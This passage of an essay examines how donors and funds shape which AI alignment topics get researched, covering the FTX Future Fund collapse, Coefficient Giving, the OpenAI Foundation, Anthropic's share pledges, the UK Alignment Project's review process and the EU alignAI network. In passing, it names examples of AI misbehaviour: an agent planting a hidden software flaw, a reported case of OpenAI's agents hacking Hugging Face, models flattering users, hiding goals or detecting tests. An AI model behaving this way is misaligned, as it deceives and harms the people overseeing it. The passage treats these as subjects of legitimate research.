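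Resolution's history also shows why it helps to have more than one funder. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) recounts that Timaeus got its first money in August 2023, when four people with budgets to give away through Manifund contributed a total of $143,000. Timaeus later won support from Open Philanthropy and eventually merged with Resolution. A few individuals thus used their own judgement to fund this line of research before the largest funder did. Manifund chose this success story to help raise money, so it is weak evidence of how such grants usually turn out.

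The foundation also changed how it gave the money. Anyone could respond to the 2025 call with 300 words, whereas Resolution negotiated its grant directly and had confirmation six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* explains that the foundation closed its governance call in January 2026 and moved staff towards finding important gaps themselves. The technical team had hoped to reopen its own call and perhaps keep it open permanently. Seeking out projects lets a funder support an organisation that doesn't exist yet, which no list of topics can do, but it favours people the grantmakers already know.

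Resolution will soon choose projects too, because its grant includes a small budget for alignment research by other groups. Its theorists may judge theoretical proposals more confidently than the 2025 evaluators could, but be less sure about experiments. For now, Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder, so Resolution's freedom to choose what to study depends on that foundation's continued support.

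## What happened when large donors left or arrived

Many other AI safety groups depend on a few donors, so a sudden change in a donor's funding is a rough test of how much that donor influences the choice of topics. If a donor leaves and work on a subject stops while the rest of the field carries on, the work probably depended on that donor, whereas if it continues, other people probably wanted to pay for it too. But funding often rises or falls for every subject at once, which can change the amount of research a great deal without changing the mix of topics.

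### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund was a charitable fund backed by the leaders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. When it launched in early 2022, it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could give as much as $1 billion. Its interests included the safe development of AI and the prevention of biological catastrophes.

The fund's public grants for AI safety between February and August 2022 came to about $32 million by one count, compared with about $73 million from Open Philanthropy in the whole year. The grants included $5 million for Ought to build Elicit, an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for Lionel Levine of Cornell University to work on alignment theory. Smaller grants paid for a training programme in machine learning safety and a survey about when AI would exceed human performance.

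The Future Fund was also trying out different ways to choose projects. In its first public update, it described an open call and a regranting programme, which gave other people budgets to award as they saw fit. When the fund collapsed, the field lost some independent decision-makers as well as money.

FTX failed in November 2022. The Future Fund's team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Some grantees never received the money they expected. Others received it but set it aside in case FTX's creditors reclaimed it.

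Open Philanthropy was the obvious replacement, but it said in *Some comments on recent FTX related events* that its available capital had also fallen over the past year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped. It paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community-building, for what it hoped would be about a month. It also expected to fund a smaller percentage of projects because it would have more to choose from.

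Some commenters on that post wanted a generous rescue. One argued that the researchers and their ideas hadn't changed, so a shortage of money should make each remaining dollar unusually valuable. Another replied that a grant from FTX didn't prove a project was worth funding, and suggested three months of financial support so that people could move on.

Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply, but only for work in its existing focus areas. According to *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, it would judge applications by its usual standards while taking into account the benefits of stability. It expected to reject some, possibly a sizeable fraction.

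Stricter standards can change the mix of topics even if nobody intends it. Suppose an evaluator funds any proposal they estimate at 7 or more out of 10, and two proposals both look like a 9. With the same levels of trust as in the earlier example, the estimate is 8.2 for the proposal in a familiar field and 7 for the one in an unfamiliar field, so both are funded. If the threshold rises to 7.5, only the one in the familiar field is.

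It is unknown whether this happened in 2022. Open Philanthropy records $753,162 to help individual grantees with career transitions, which was only part of its response because it listed grants to organisations elsewhere. The record doesn't show whether the individuals changed subject or left the field. There also appears to be no public list of the AI safety projects that ended because of the collapse. The amount of work was documented to have been interrupted, but there is no clear evidence that any line of alignment research disappeared.

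Researchers could still test whether the change of funder affected which topics grantees studied. The date of FTX's collapse had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's research, so grantees paid in July 2022 were probably similar to those still waiting for their money in November. If the unpaid grantees later moved towards Open Philanthropy's preferred topics and the paid ones did not, the change of funder would be the likely reason.

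### Good Ventures leaves some areas

Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas in 2024 is a more direct test, because the foundation dropped certain subjects while still funding most others. That June it announced that it would leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. It did not publish a full list, but the areas included research on wild animal welfare, work on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, known as digital minds research. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs an online forum where many alignment researchers publish, also lost Good Ventures' support.

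The foundation's reasons had more to do with capacity than with money. Dustin Moskovitz said publicly that each additional subject also took up attention and energy, and could affect the reputation of the couple's other work. A donor with plenty left to give can therefore stop funding a subject without having concluded that the research is bad.

Other donors took up at least some of this work. By 2026 Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had a fund for digital minds, and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures listed the welfare of AI systems among its interests. Moskovitz was among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a grant programme announced by Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, so the break with that group was incomplete. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animals, was still operating in November 2026. Its director told the Associated Press that effective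 altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

These subjects survived, but that doesn't show how much work was lost in the meantime. The new donors may have planned to support them anyway. Digital minds is related to alignment research but not part of it, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of what would happen if the main donor left technical safety.

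Coefficient Giving can reduce its dependence on Good Ventures by finding more donors. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from other donors, more than double the previous year's amount. But it directed over $1 billion in total, so Good Ventures still provided roughly four fifths of the money.

### Growth at Coefficient Giving

The growth in funding since 2024 is better documented than the earlier losses. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, although its chief executive had warned in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

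Between 2024 and 2025 the mix of funding seems to have changed as well. Technical safety grants rose from $46 million to $157 million, which would raise their share of the total from about 27% to 45%. The foundation published the technical figures and the totals in different documents, which may not use the same categories. If they do, the rest of the programme also grew, from $122 million to $194 million, so technical research did not expand at its expense. The figures don't show which technical questions gained most.

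Much of the growth in 2026 came from existing grantees doing more. Coefficient Giving encouraged strong organisations to propose larger budgets, including more money for computing and higher salaries. It recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. That was more than double its support for Epoch over the previous four years. Epoch planned to roughly triple its capacity and start new programmes on the economics of AI. The new programmes change what Epoch studies, while its larger teams for testing models and collecting data mostly expand its existing work.

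The amount of research probably hasn't grown as fast as the money. Epoch's $68 million all counts towards the year it was committed, but it works out at about $23 million a year. Some of the salary money will also go towards paying existing researchers more, because nonprofits compete with AI companies where safety researchers can earn millions of dollars a year.

The increase came partly because many experts, including the leader of Coefficient Giving's AI work, had come to expect very powerful AI sooner. The foundation also expected a wave of new donors who had grown rich from AI, and it wanted organisations to hire people and make plans early so that they could use the new money well. These expected donations were therefore already enlarging the field before most of the donors could sell their shares.

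### A new donor with wider interests

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with assets of about $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a *New York Times* report on the foundation's tax filing. Nearly all of the year-end total was OpenAI stock and rights to receive more of it. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. It has since approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions of dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting.

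Only part of that money is for safety. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation's chair, Taylor, also lists medical research, work on jobs and the economy, and community programmes. Safety falls under "AI resilience", which aims to prepare society for the risks of more capable AI. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads this work and describes four areas of it in *Resilience in the age of AI*: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants at the time.

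The work on model safety is close to the technical safety framing. It includes alignment research, independent testing, and ways to check that companies deploy models safely. The young people's programme is closer to the sociotechnical framing. It plans to fund independent research on how AI affects children's relationships, learning and development. That might well include the study of lonely teenagers that Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind would probably filter out.

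Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on technical alignment, but that the foundation now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle". The stated priorities of people at OpenAI have changed, but it isn't yet clear whether researchers are studying different things, because the foundation doesn't appear to have published how it divided the $130 million among the four areas. None of the four is about who should decide which values an AI system serves, the question that OpenAI's nonprofit paid ten teams to explore in 2023.

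People can also change a funder's priorities after it has announced them. Paul Christiano, a prominent technical alignment researcher, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. His presence could help alignment research compete for money with medicine and the foundation's other programmes, though it is too early to tell.

### Money from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which could bring even more charitable money. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the sources. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Its staff have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion, and the company adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees and one for each given by newer employees. The match also costs Anthropic's shareholders money, as Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill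 for Shareholders*. The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price.

The value of these promises changes with the share price. Canelakes values the fund, staff pledges and company match at a total of $136 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, and $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November. If the shares rose to 50% above the offer price, the total would be about $204 billion, and Anthropic's board could then add another 2% of the company to the fund.

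Nobody knows how much will go to alignment research. One percent of the $144 billion would be $1.44 billion, in the same range as Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for all of 2026. But Anthropic's other recent commitments include $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on employment and $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI. The Public Benefit Fund may also pay groups of people directly, including workers affected by AI. Pollard found that global poverty and animal welfare charities were preparing for donations from Anthropic's staff.

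The money will also take time to arrive. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait up to a year after the listing. Employees can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. These accounts have no minimum annual payout, so the money could stay there for years. For now, the listing affects the field mainly by changing other people's plans.

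### When safety research depends on AI share prices

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies is coming to depend on their valuations. One danger is bias. Suppose a charity holds shares in an AI company and pays a researcher to test its latest model. If the researcher finds a flaw serious enough to delay the model's release, the share price may fall, leaving the charity with less to give away.

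If OpenAI's value fell by 1%, the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion stake would shrink by about $1.7 billion, roughly 13 times the resilience grants it was finalising. This exposure could influence research even if the foundation's staff suppressed no findings. They might find it easier to fund work that makes a product more reliable than work on whether the company should sell it at all. That could disadvantage some technical safety research as well as studies of harm to users. There is no public evidence that the foundation has chosen grants this way.

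Another danger is that donors' budgets all fall at once. In 2022 Meta's share price fell and FTX collapsed, so Open Philanthropy had less money just as more groups needed its help. If the field's main donors all hold shares in AI companies, a crash in the sector could repeat this on a much larger scale. This would mostly reduce the amount of research, though research on the topics with the fewest other donors would probably shrink most.

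Tuna and Moskovitz, who were early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to a spokesperson whom Pollard cites. The usual reply to the worry about bias is that donors can no longer profit from or direct shares they have given away. The transfer does answer the suspicion that Tuna and Moskovitz fund safety research to enrich themselves. But the nonprofit may still have more to spend if Anthropic does well, and donors who give up ownership of shares don't always give up control over the company or the grants.

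| Donor | Who holds the shares | Say in the company | Say over grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation | Controls OpenAI | The foundation chooses |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | A company that Anthropic wholly owns | Not yet explained | Anthropic has promised more details |
| Anthropic's founders | The founders, until they give them away | Joint control of 50.1% of most shareholder votes | Founders have yet to decide on recipients |
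| Anthropic's staff | Staff, until they give them away | No special control reported | Staff can recommend grants if they use a donor-advised fund |
| Tuna and Moskovitz | An undisclosed nonprofit | Not public | Not public for this stake |

The reply is weakest for Anthropic's founders. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that the founders vote jointly through a special share. Each founder could give away up to 98% of the main class of shares they held at the listing and still take part in that vote, although a separate trust limits the founders' power because it can appoint most of the board. If they all gave the promised 80%, they would still keep shares worth about $28 billion at the offer price. The pledge is also not legally binding.

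Donors can show some independence by paying for research that could embarrass AI companies. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. But Tuna and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, so trouble for OpenAI would not obviously have hurt their investment. A better test will be whether donors whose money comes from Anthropic pay for research that could embarrass Anthropic.

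A charity can remove most of the conflict by selling the shares and investing the money in something unrelated to AI. This would also protect its grantees from a crash in the sector. But Anthropic's founders and most of its staff can't move the bulk of what they have pledged into safer investments until the restrictions on selling end.

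## The UK Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, leads a fund for alignment research called the Alignment Project. A government can pay for such research whether or not AI companies' shares rise, but several AI companies also help pay for this fund. It opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the first backers included Canada's AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, which offered up to £5 million in computing credits.

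In February 2026 another £12 million brought the total to £27 million. The new backers included Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and OpenAI, whose share was £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI announced the first 60 winners at the same time, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. An equal split of the £27 million would give each winner £450,000.

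### Alignment as collective security

A project was in scope if it addressed one of two questions in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. The first, which UK AISI calls AI control, is how to stop AI systems from doing things that threaten "our collective security", even if the systems try to. The second is how to design systems that don't try to do such things. Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its software, and the agent might plant a hidden flaw to exploit later. Control research might produce a monitor that catches the flaw, while work on the second question might change the agent's training so that it never tries to plant one.

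Both questions belong to the technical safety framing. "Collective security" is vague, but it suggests harm to a whole society, and it would be hard to describe a mental-health chatbot that talks one user out of seeing a therapist that way. Research on why the chatbot flatters people could still qualify, because UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) confirms that a focused project could cover sycophancy and deception. As with Open Philanthropy's call, the question of who should define good advice had no obvious place.

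The fund's backers often describe alignment more broadly. At the launch, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, talked about AI systems acting in people's best interests, and Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences wanted AI behaviour to be "aligned with human values". On the fund's website, UK AISI defines alignment as developing systems that operate "according to our goals". These phrases could also cover the sociotechnical framing, though it is unclear from them whose goals or values should count when people disagree. Applicants had to work with the narrower version because the two questions set the fund's scope.

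UK AISI was more flexible about researchers' methods than about the problem they studied. It had no preference between theory and experiments, and it accepted studies of governance, policy and international relations if they fitted its priorities.

### An agenda arranged by discipline

UK AISI sorted *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* mostly by academic field, whereas Open Philanthropy had sorted its 2025 call by safety problem. The agenda has eleven parts: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), cognitive science, interpretability, benchmark design, methods for adjusting a trained model, and AI control. They run roughly from theory to experiment. UK AISI suggested that readers go straight to their own field.

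This arrangement should make it easier for researchers from other fields to start working on alignment. An economist who had never read an alignment paper could open the part on economics and look for a problem that suited their methods. But UK AISI had already set the project's aim. Some economists study how to combine the preferences of people who disagree, which bears directly on whose values an AI system should serve. To win a grant, they would have had to connect that work to one of the two security questions. Researchers in law, sociology, political science and philosophy could also apply, but the agenda had no part on their fields for them to start from.

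UK AISI wrote that it had deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. That description fits the theoretical parts of its agenda, since Open Philanthropy's call, published five months earlier, had leaned towards experiments. One forum reader, in *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, found the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". But the description doesn't fit the parts on interpretability and AI control, which were already priorities for Open Philanthropy, or the part on benchmarks, on which Open Philanthropy had spent heavily in 2024.

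A funder's influence is easier to detect when the funder backs neglected subjects. If many cryptographers begin to publish on alignment after 2026, there will be fewer other possible explanations than if more computer scientists publish on interpretability. But the evidence is already becoming harder to interpret, because Coefficient Giving has since made its large grant for theory to Resolution, which UK AISI's former chief scientist helped found.

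Some parts of the agenda are more detailed than others. UK AISI warned that this mostly reflected what its staff and collaborators had worked on, not how important each area was. Open Philanthropy had given a similar warning about its list. Applicants in the detailed areas still had an advantage, because they could see more clearly what UK AISI would consider relevant.

The fund's expert advisers may also have influenced its preference for theoretical research. Four of the seven are professors of computer science or machine learning, and two of them, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, publicly praised the fund for supporting work that aims at provable guarantees. The other three are a psychologist, a Google DeepMind scientist and the head of Redwood Research.

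### From application to payment

Applicants first submitted an expression of interest. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, they had up to 500 words for the problem and their approach, 500 for the expected results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. They also listed up to five relevant earlier works and chose the part of the agenda closest to their project. Having to make that choice could lead applicants to change a project before anyone at UK AISI had read about it. For example, a team interested in people's dependence on chatbots might have recast dependence as a flaw in how developers train models.

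UK AISI then judged each application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability to deliver. Applications had to pass all five criteria, so UK AISI would reject a proposal whose subject it considered irrelevant, even if the team was excellent and the method original. The reviewers at this stage were UK AISI's "research sponsors", the experts who would later help shortlisted applicants.

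UK AISI made most of its rejections at the shortlisting stage. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 (about one in eight), and funded 60 of those. It therefore rejected at least 699 applications based on a short form, compared with 41 after a full proposal.

The reviewers may also have had to work quickly. The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist, or more than 100 applications a day. Reviewers could have started reading before the deadline, and the timetable may have slipped, since UK AISI planned to notify winners by 19 November 2025 but announced them the following February. If they did have to read that fast, they would have had little time to learn about unfamiliar subjects. Unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback, so someone rejected for weak relevance might have blamed the method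 or the budget.

The timetable allowed four weeks for shortlisted applicants to revise their proposals with an assigned sponsor, though UK AISI said three was typical. The sponsor could advise on the project's scope, aims, methods, risks and budget, and checked the final proposal before the applicant submitted it. UK AISI also helped applicants improve their "theory of change", the series of steps by which the research is supposed to make AI safer.

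This is probably the stage at which UK AISI could change a project most. For example, if a team wanted to survey chatbot users about the advice they would like, a sponsor might suggest using the answers to train a model, then testing whether the model still hides its mistakes. The team might agree because it thought this was a better project, or because it wanted the money. 80,000 Hours described the danger of mistaking a suggestion for a condition, and that danger seems greater when the adviser comes from the organisation running the competition. UK AISI could measure the effect by comparing the first and final versions of the 101 shortlisted proposals.

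The assigned sponsor could not sit on the final panel, because UK AISI did not want sponsors arguing for projects they had helped to write. An independent panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions. This protected applicants from one kind of favouritism, but sponsors still had influence because they had already helped to revise the proposals the panel was judging.

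Each of the fund's backers could also score proposals by its own criteria, so the Alignment Project worked partly like a shared application form for several funders. CIFAR, for instance, paid for four projects led by researchers in Canada (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). For-profit companies could receive venture capital in return for shares, so their projects might need to lead to something they could sell. Having several funders gives an unusual proposal more chances, provided at least one is interested in its subject. UK AISI does not appear to have published how it combined the scores.

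Winners normally receive their money monthly, after doing the work and reporting on agreed milestones. They typically also have a monthly call with their sponsor. If a team can't finish the project, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back. A researcher who finds a better question in the third month therefore has a strong reason to stay with the old one, unlike the Hughes Institute's investigators, who were free to change direction. Paying in arrears is also harder on a small nonprofit than on a university, which can usually cover a month's wages.

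Grant length also affects which projects are feasible. UK AISI generally recommended 6 to 24 months, but only 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly. A team that needed ethical approval to follow chatbot users for half a year would probably not finish in that time, while a team running experiments on a model might. The limit was not strict, and at least one group won UK government funding for two years.

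Researchers could use the Swedish study's method and compare the later work of the winners with that of the 41 shortlisted applicants who were not funded. But the sponsors advised both groups, so this comparison would not show the effect of that advice. To detect it, researchers would need to follow applicants who narrowly missed the shortlist.

### Ten of the 60 awards

The winners came from eight countries. The table classifies ten of their projects. UK AISI described three to illustrate the fund's range, and Brooks describes the four Canadian ones. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports two more, and the ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, announced the tenth. These ten projects are not a random sample, so they can't show how the whole £27 million was divided.

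| Lead researchers | Field | Subject | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero, a nonprofit | Computer science | An AI system that weighs its sources and checks its own hypotheses | Technical |
| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | Economics | Incentives, information and memory for AI systems | Mainly technical |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Physics and machine learning | Making the result of training easier to predict | Technical |
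| Zhijing Jin | Game theory | Guarantees about groups of AI agents | Technical |
| Linglong Kong | Statistics | Whether more training can correct misbehaviour after release | Technical |
| Yonatan Kahn | Physics | How models learn from simulated particle-physics data | Technical, with an indirect link to safety |
| Bei Jiang | Statistics | Estimating the chance of very rare failures | Technical |
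| Ben Van Roy | Mathematics | How training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system | Technical |
| John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | Statistics | The data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences | Some of both |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | Machine learning | Models' ability to detect that someone is testing them | Technical |

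Eight of the ten draw on economics, game theory, statistics, physics or mathematics, so UK AISI seems to have attracted a variety of methods. The framing varies much less. Only two projects deal much with what users want, and neither is mainly about who should decide when people disagree. Duchi's comes closest to the sociotechnical framing. A chatbot user might rate a comforting answer highly and later wish the chatbot had been frank, so the rating would be poor evidence of what the user really wanted. But this is still a problem of measuring preferences accurately, much like the one Owain Evans's project addressed with Future of Life Institute funding in 2015.

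The economists Bergemann and Morris work on mechanism design, which studies how to write rules so that people who pursue their own interests still produce a good result. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them. Their project looks for similar rules for AI systems. One part models how a system adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates, which would be relevant to a chatbot that learns to flatter its users.

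The other part concerns memory, which a developer can control in an AI system far more easily than an employer can in a person. For example, an overseer checking whether a model's answers are honest could ask the same question several times and erase the model's memory after each answer, so that the model couldn't keep a false story consistent by remembering what it had said. This example is only an illustration, and the announcement doesn't go into this much detail. Economists have had little reason to design rules for people whose memories can be erased, so the fund may have led these two to a new question within their own subject.

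Jiang's project applies statistics to failures that ordinary tests are unlikely to find. If a model does something dangerous once in a million requests, a company that tests it on 100,000 requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure at all. If the company then released the model and users sent it ten million requests a day, it would fail about ten times daily.

Statisticians have standard tools for such problems, which Brooks notes are underused in testing language models. One of them breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones:

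chance of failure = chance of step 1 × chance of step 2, given step 1 × chance of step 3, given step 2

If the failure takes three steps, each with a one in 100 chance, its overall chance is one in a million, but a tester can estimate each step's chance from a few thousand trials. The difficulty is finding steps that actually lead to the failure. Open Philanthropy had starred a related problem in its 2025 call, so at least one safety funder had already considered the subject.

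Kahn's project is harder to classify. It uses simulated physics data, whose true structure the researchers know, to test how AI systems learn and how their performance changes with size. The results could help safety researchers predict what future models will do, but a physicist might want them for their own sake and do the research without alignment funding. UK AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, which covers AI security more broadly, tells applicants to propose research that would not happen without its money. The Alignment Project's five criteria include no such requirement.

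The Alignment Project made an award to LawZero, whose founder, Yoshua Bengio, is also one of the advisers who guide the project's research focus. UK AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest when reviewing proposals, and there is no public evidence that Bengio had any say in this award. But an adviser who helps set a fund's priorities can benefit their own organisation without seeing its application.

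### Research on society under another name

UK AISI also funds research on how AI affects society, but not as alignment research. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, its Systemic AI Safety Grants support 20 projects on risks that arise as society comes to depend on AI in areas such as healthcare, financial markets and energy grids. One aim is to understand how AI systems interact with their social and economic surroundings. This was UK AISI's first grant scheme, so it predates the Alignment Project.

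Suppose a health service gives millions of patients access to the same mental-health chatbot. Researchers working on systemic safety might study what would happen to patients if the chatbot suddenly failed, or whether clinics had cut so many staff that they could no longer cope without it. Whether the chatbot had learned a hidden goal might be a question for alignment researchers. Both projects could be useful to the same hospital, but they would probably have different reviewers and become part of different research networks.

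UK AISI encouraged people whose systemic safety proposals had been rejected to apply to the Alignment Project, which suggests it expected at least some projects to fit both schemes. These applicants would still have had to explain their work in terms of the two security questions, and a few may have changed their research to make the explanation more convincing.

CIFAR draws a similar line in Canada. It supports four alignment projects and, in a separate stream, safety research that includes a project on "socio-technical solutions" to problems with the reliability of information and people's understanding of AI. Researchers in both countries can get public money for studying AI's effects on people, so the boundary mostly affects what policymakers and other scientists come to think of as alignment.

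### Company money in a government fund

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total, enough for 12 average-sized projects. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project as First 60 Grants*, OpenAI said its contribution would not affect how projects were chosen and would only fund more of the approved teams. The timing makes this plausible, because OpenAI joined publicly on the day the awards came out, about five months after the application deadline, and UK AISI had written the agenda long before that.

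If OpenAI's account is right, its money increased the amount of research without changing how UK AISI ranked the proposals. The rules allowed more influence than that, because any backer could score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the start, and it isn't publicly known whether either used this power.

Companies can also influence the fund without scoring applications. UK AISI referred applicants who wanted more ideas to lists of research problems by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The lists are a sensible source because company researchers know a great deal about how advanced models fail, but these researchers have less reason to list questions about whether their employer should release a product or who should control it. Amazon's computing credits also favour some methods, since they help teams that train models but are of almost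 no use to teams that interview people.

The government has its own reason to prefer research that makes AI more dependable. At the launch it described a lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, and it expected alignment research to remove that barrier. This interest overlaps with the companies', so the fund might have had much the same agenda without their money. Both the government and the companies would be less likely to welcome a study concluding that people were right not to trust a particular use of AI.

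UK AISI has a further conflict of interest because it tests new AI models and may have to criticise products made by companies that pay into its research fund. Nobody has shown that the money has softened its findings, and £5.6 million is a small sum for OpenAI. But the government's reliance on these companies is growing. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give a new government biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

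### The missing second round

When UK AISI announced the 60 awards, it promised to open another round that summer. It later wrote, in an undated notice on the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. As of early December, UK AISI does not appear to have opened a second round or explained why its plans changed.

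Lack of money is probably not the whole explanation. The Treasury's October package gave UK AISI an extra £120 million, mainly to test AI systems, study their risks and develop technical standards, but some of this could still go to alignment grants. A shortage of people may also have been a reason, because every shortlisted applicant needed a sponsor and members of UK AISI's alignment team had left to start Resolution. UK AISI has not said that a shortage of people was the reason.

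The delay matters most for the people the fund was meant to attract. Established alignment researchers can apply to Coefficient Giving or Schmidt Sciences, but an economist or statistician whose first alignment project ends after a year may find it easier to return to their old subject, as grantees in other fields often did. UK AISI had told rejected applicants that they could revise their proposals for a later round. Some may have spent months moving their work towards its agenda, and they now have no date for the next round.

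## alignAI: a European doctoral network on human values in language models

The UK Alignment Project set the research problem and let applicants choose the method, whereas the European Union's doctoral networks let applicants choose both. These networks belong to the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, a researcher training programme that has supported more than 150,000 people since 1996, according to the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) at the Technical University of Munich. IEAI coordinates alignAI, a network that trains 17 PhD candidates to align large language models with human values. Its framing is mostly sociotechnical, although the EU did not ask for that.

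### Rules that leave the theme open

To apply for a doctoral network, at least three organisations in different countries write a joint proposal that describes the research, the training and each candidate's project. Outside experts mark it out of 5 for excellence, impact and implementation, and weight the marks:

total out of 100 = 20 × (0.5 × excellence + 0.3 × impact + 0.2 × implementation)

A proposal needs a score of at least 70 to be eligible, and usually a much higher one to win. The excellence criterion covers the quality of the training and supervision as well as the science, and the experts consider whether the project combines disciplines. The impact criterion covers the candidates' careers and the expected benefits to science, society and the economy.

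These criteria give applied work an advantage. Suppose two proposals both score 4.8 for excellence and 4.5 for implementation. One is about mathematical guarantees for future AI systems and gets 3.5 for impact because its benefits seem distant. The other gets 4.5 for impact because a hospital is waiting to try its results. Their totals are 87 and 93, a gap that could easily decide which one wins. But the experts could regard preventing a catastrophe as a very large benefit, so the criteria don't rule out technical safety.

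Candidates also spend time on secondment at partner organisations. This favours subjects for which an organisation outside a university, such as a newspaper, a clinic or an AI company, could host a PhD student.

The mobility rule bars candidates who have lived or worked in the host country for more than 12 of the 36 months before starting. This spreads researchers and ideas around Europe, but it could hamper research that depends on knowing a place well. Someone hired in Denmark to interview Danish families will often be a newcomer who doesn't speak Danish, unless the network finds a Dane who has been living abroad.

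### Who works on what

The EU allocated more than €3.5 million to fund 13 of the 17 doctoral candidates for three years, or about €270,000 each, according to IEAI's *new doctoral positions announced*. Five partners in Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Israel employ these 13, and two Swiss institutions, EPFL and the Idiap Research Institute, host the other four. The project runs from September 2024 to August 2028, according to Idiap's *ALIGNAI*.

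The applicants' earlier interests help explain the theme. IEAI already worked on the ethics of AI. Andrea Cavallaro, who helped start the network, develops systems that detect hate speech, according to EPFL's *AI tools are cultural artifacts, not neutral software*.

CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists two guiding principles for alignAI. Explainability means that people can understand why a model produced an answer. Fairness means that people have access to AI and its decisions affect them equally. The first principle overlaps with the technical safety framing, because explanations are meant to help people oversee and audit models. But the project's stated aim is to reduce harm to people and society from the spread of language models, and its description doesn't mention systems that escape human control.

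The network applies these principles to education, mental health and news. Nine candidates work on these three areas, and those from the social sciences and humanities are "twinned" with those from technical disciplines. The other eight work on questions that arise in all three.

Several posts have subjects of this broader kind. One candidate maps society's values and studies how language models affect vulnerable groups. Another develops a way to evaluate models from the user's point of view, the subject of TU/e's *PhD on Developing a User-centric AI evaluation framework for LLMs*. A third studies what philosophy implies about explainability and fairness. According to TU/e's *PhD on Philosophical Constraints on the Explainability and Fairness of LLMs*, that candidate has two supervisors in Eindhoven and is also supervised by Cavallaro, an engineer, and Christoph Lütge, the ethicist who directs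 IEAI. A single adviser therefore has less control over the topic than in an ordinary doctorate.

The industry partners include the publisher DPG Media, the data company Datacation and Fujitsu Germany. None of the partners is a leading developer of language models. On secondment, candidates can see how a newsroom or clinic uses a model, but they have little chance to influence how the developer trains it.

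### Two candidates and a mental-health assistant

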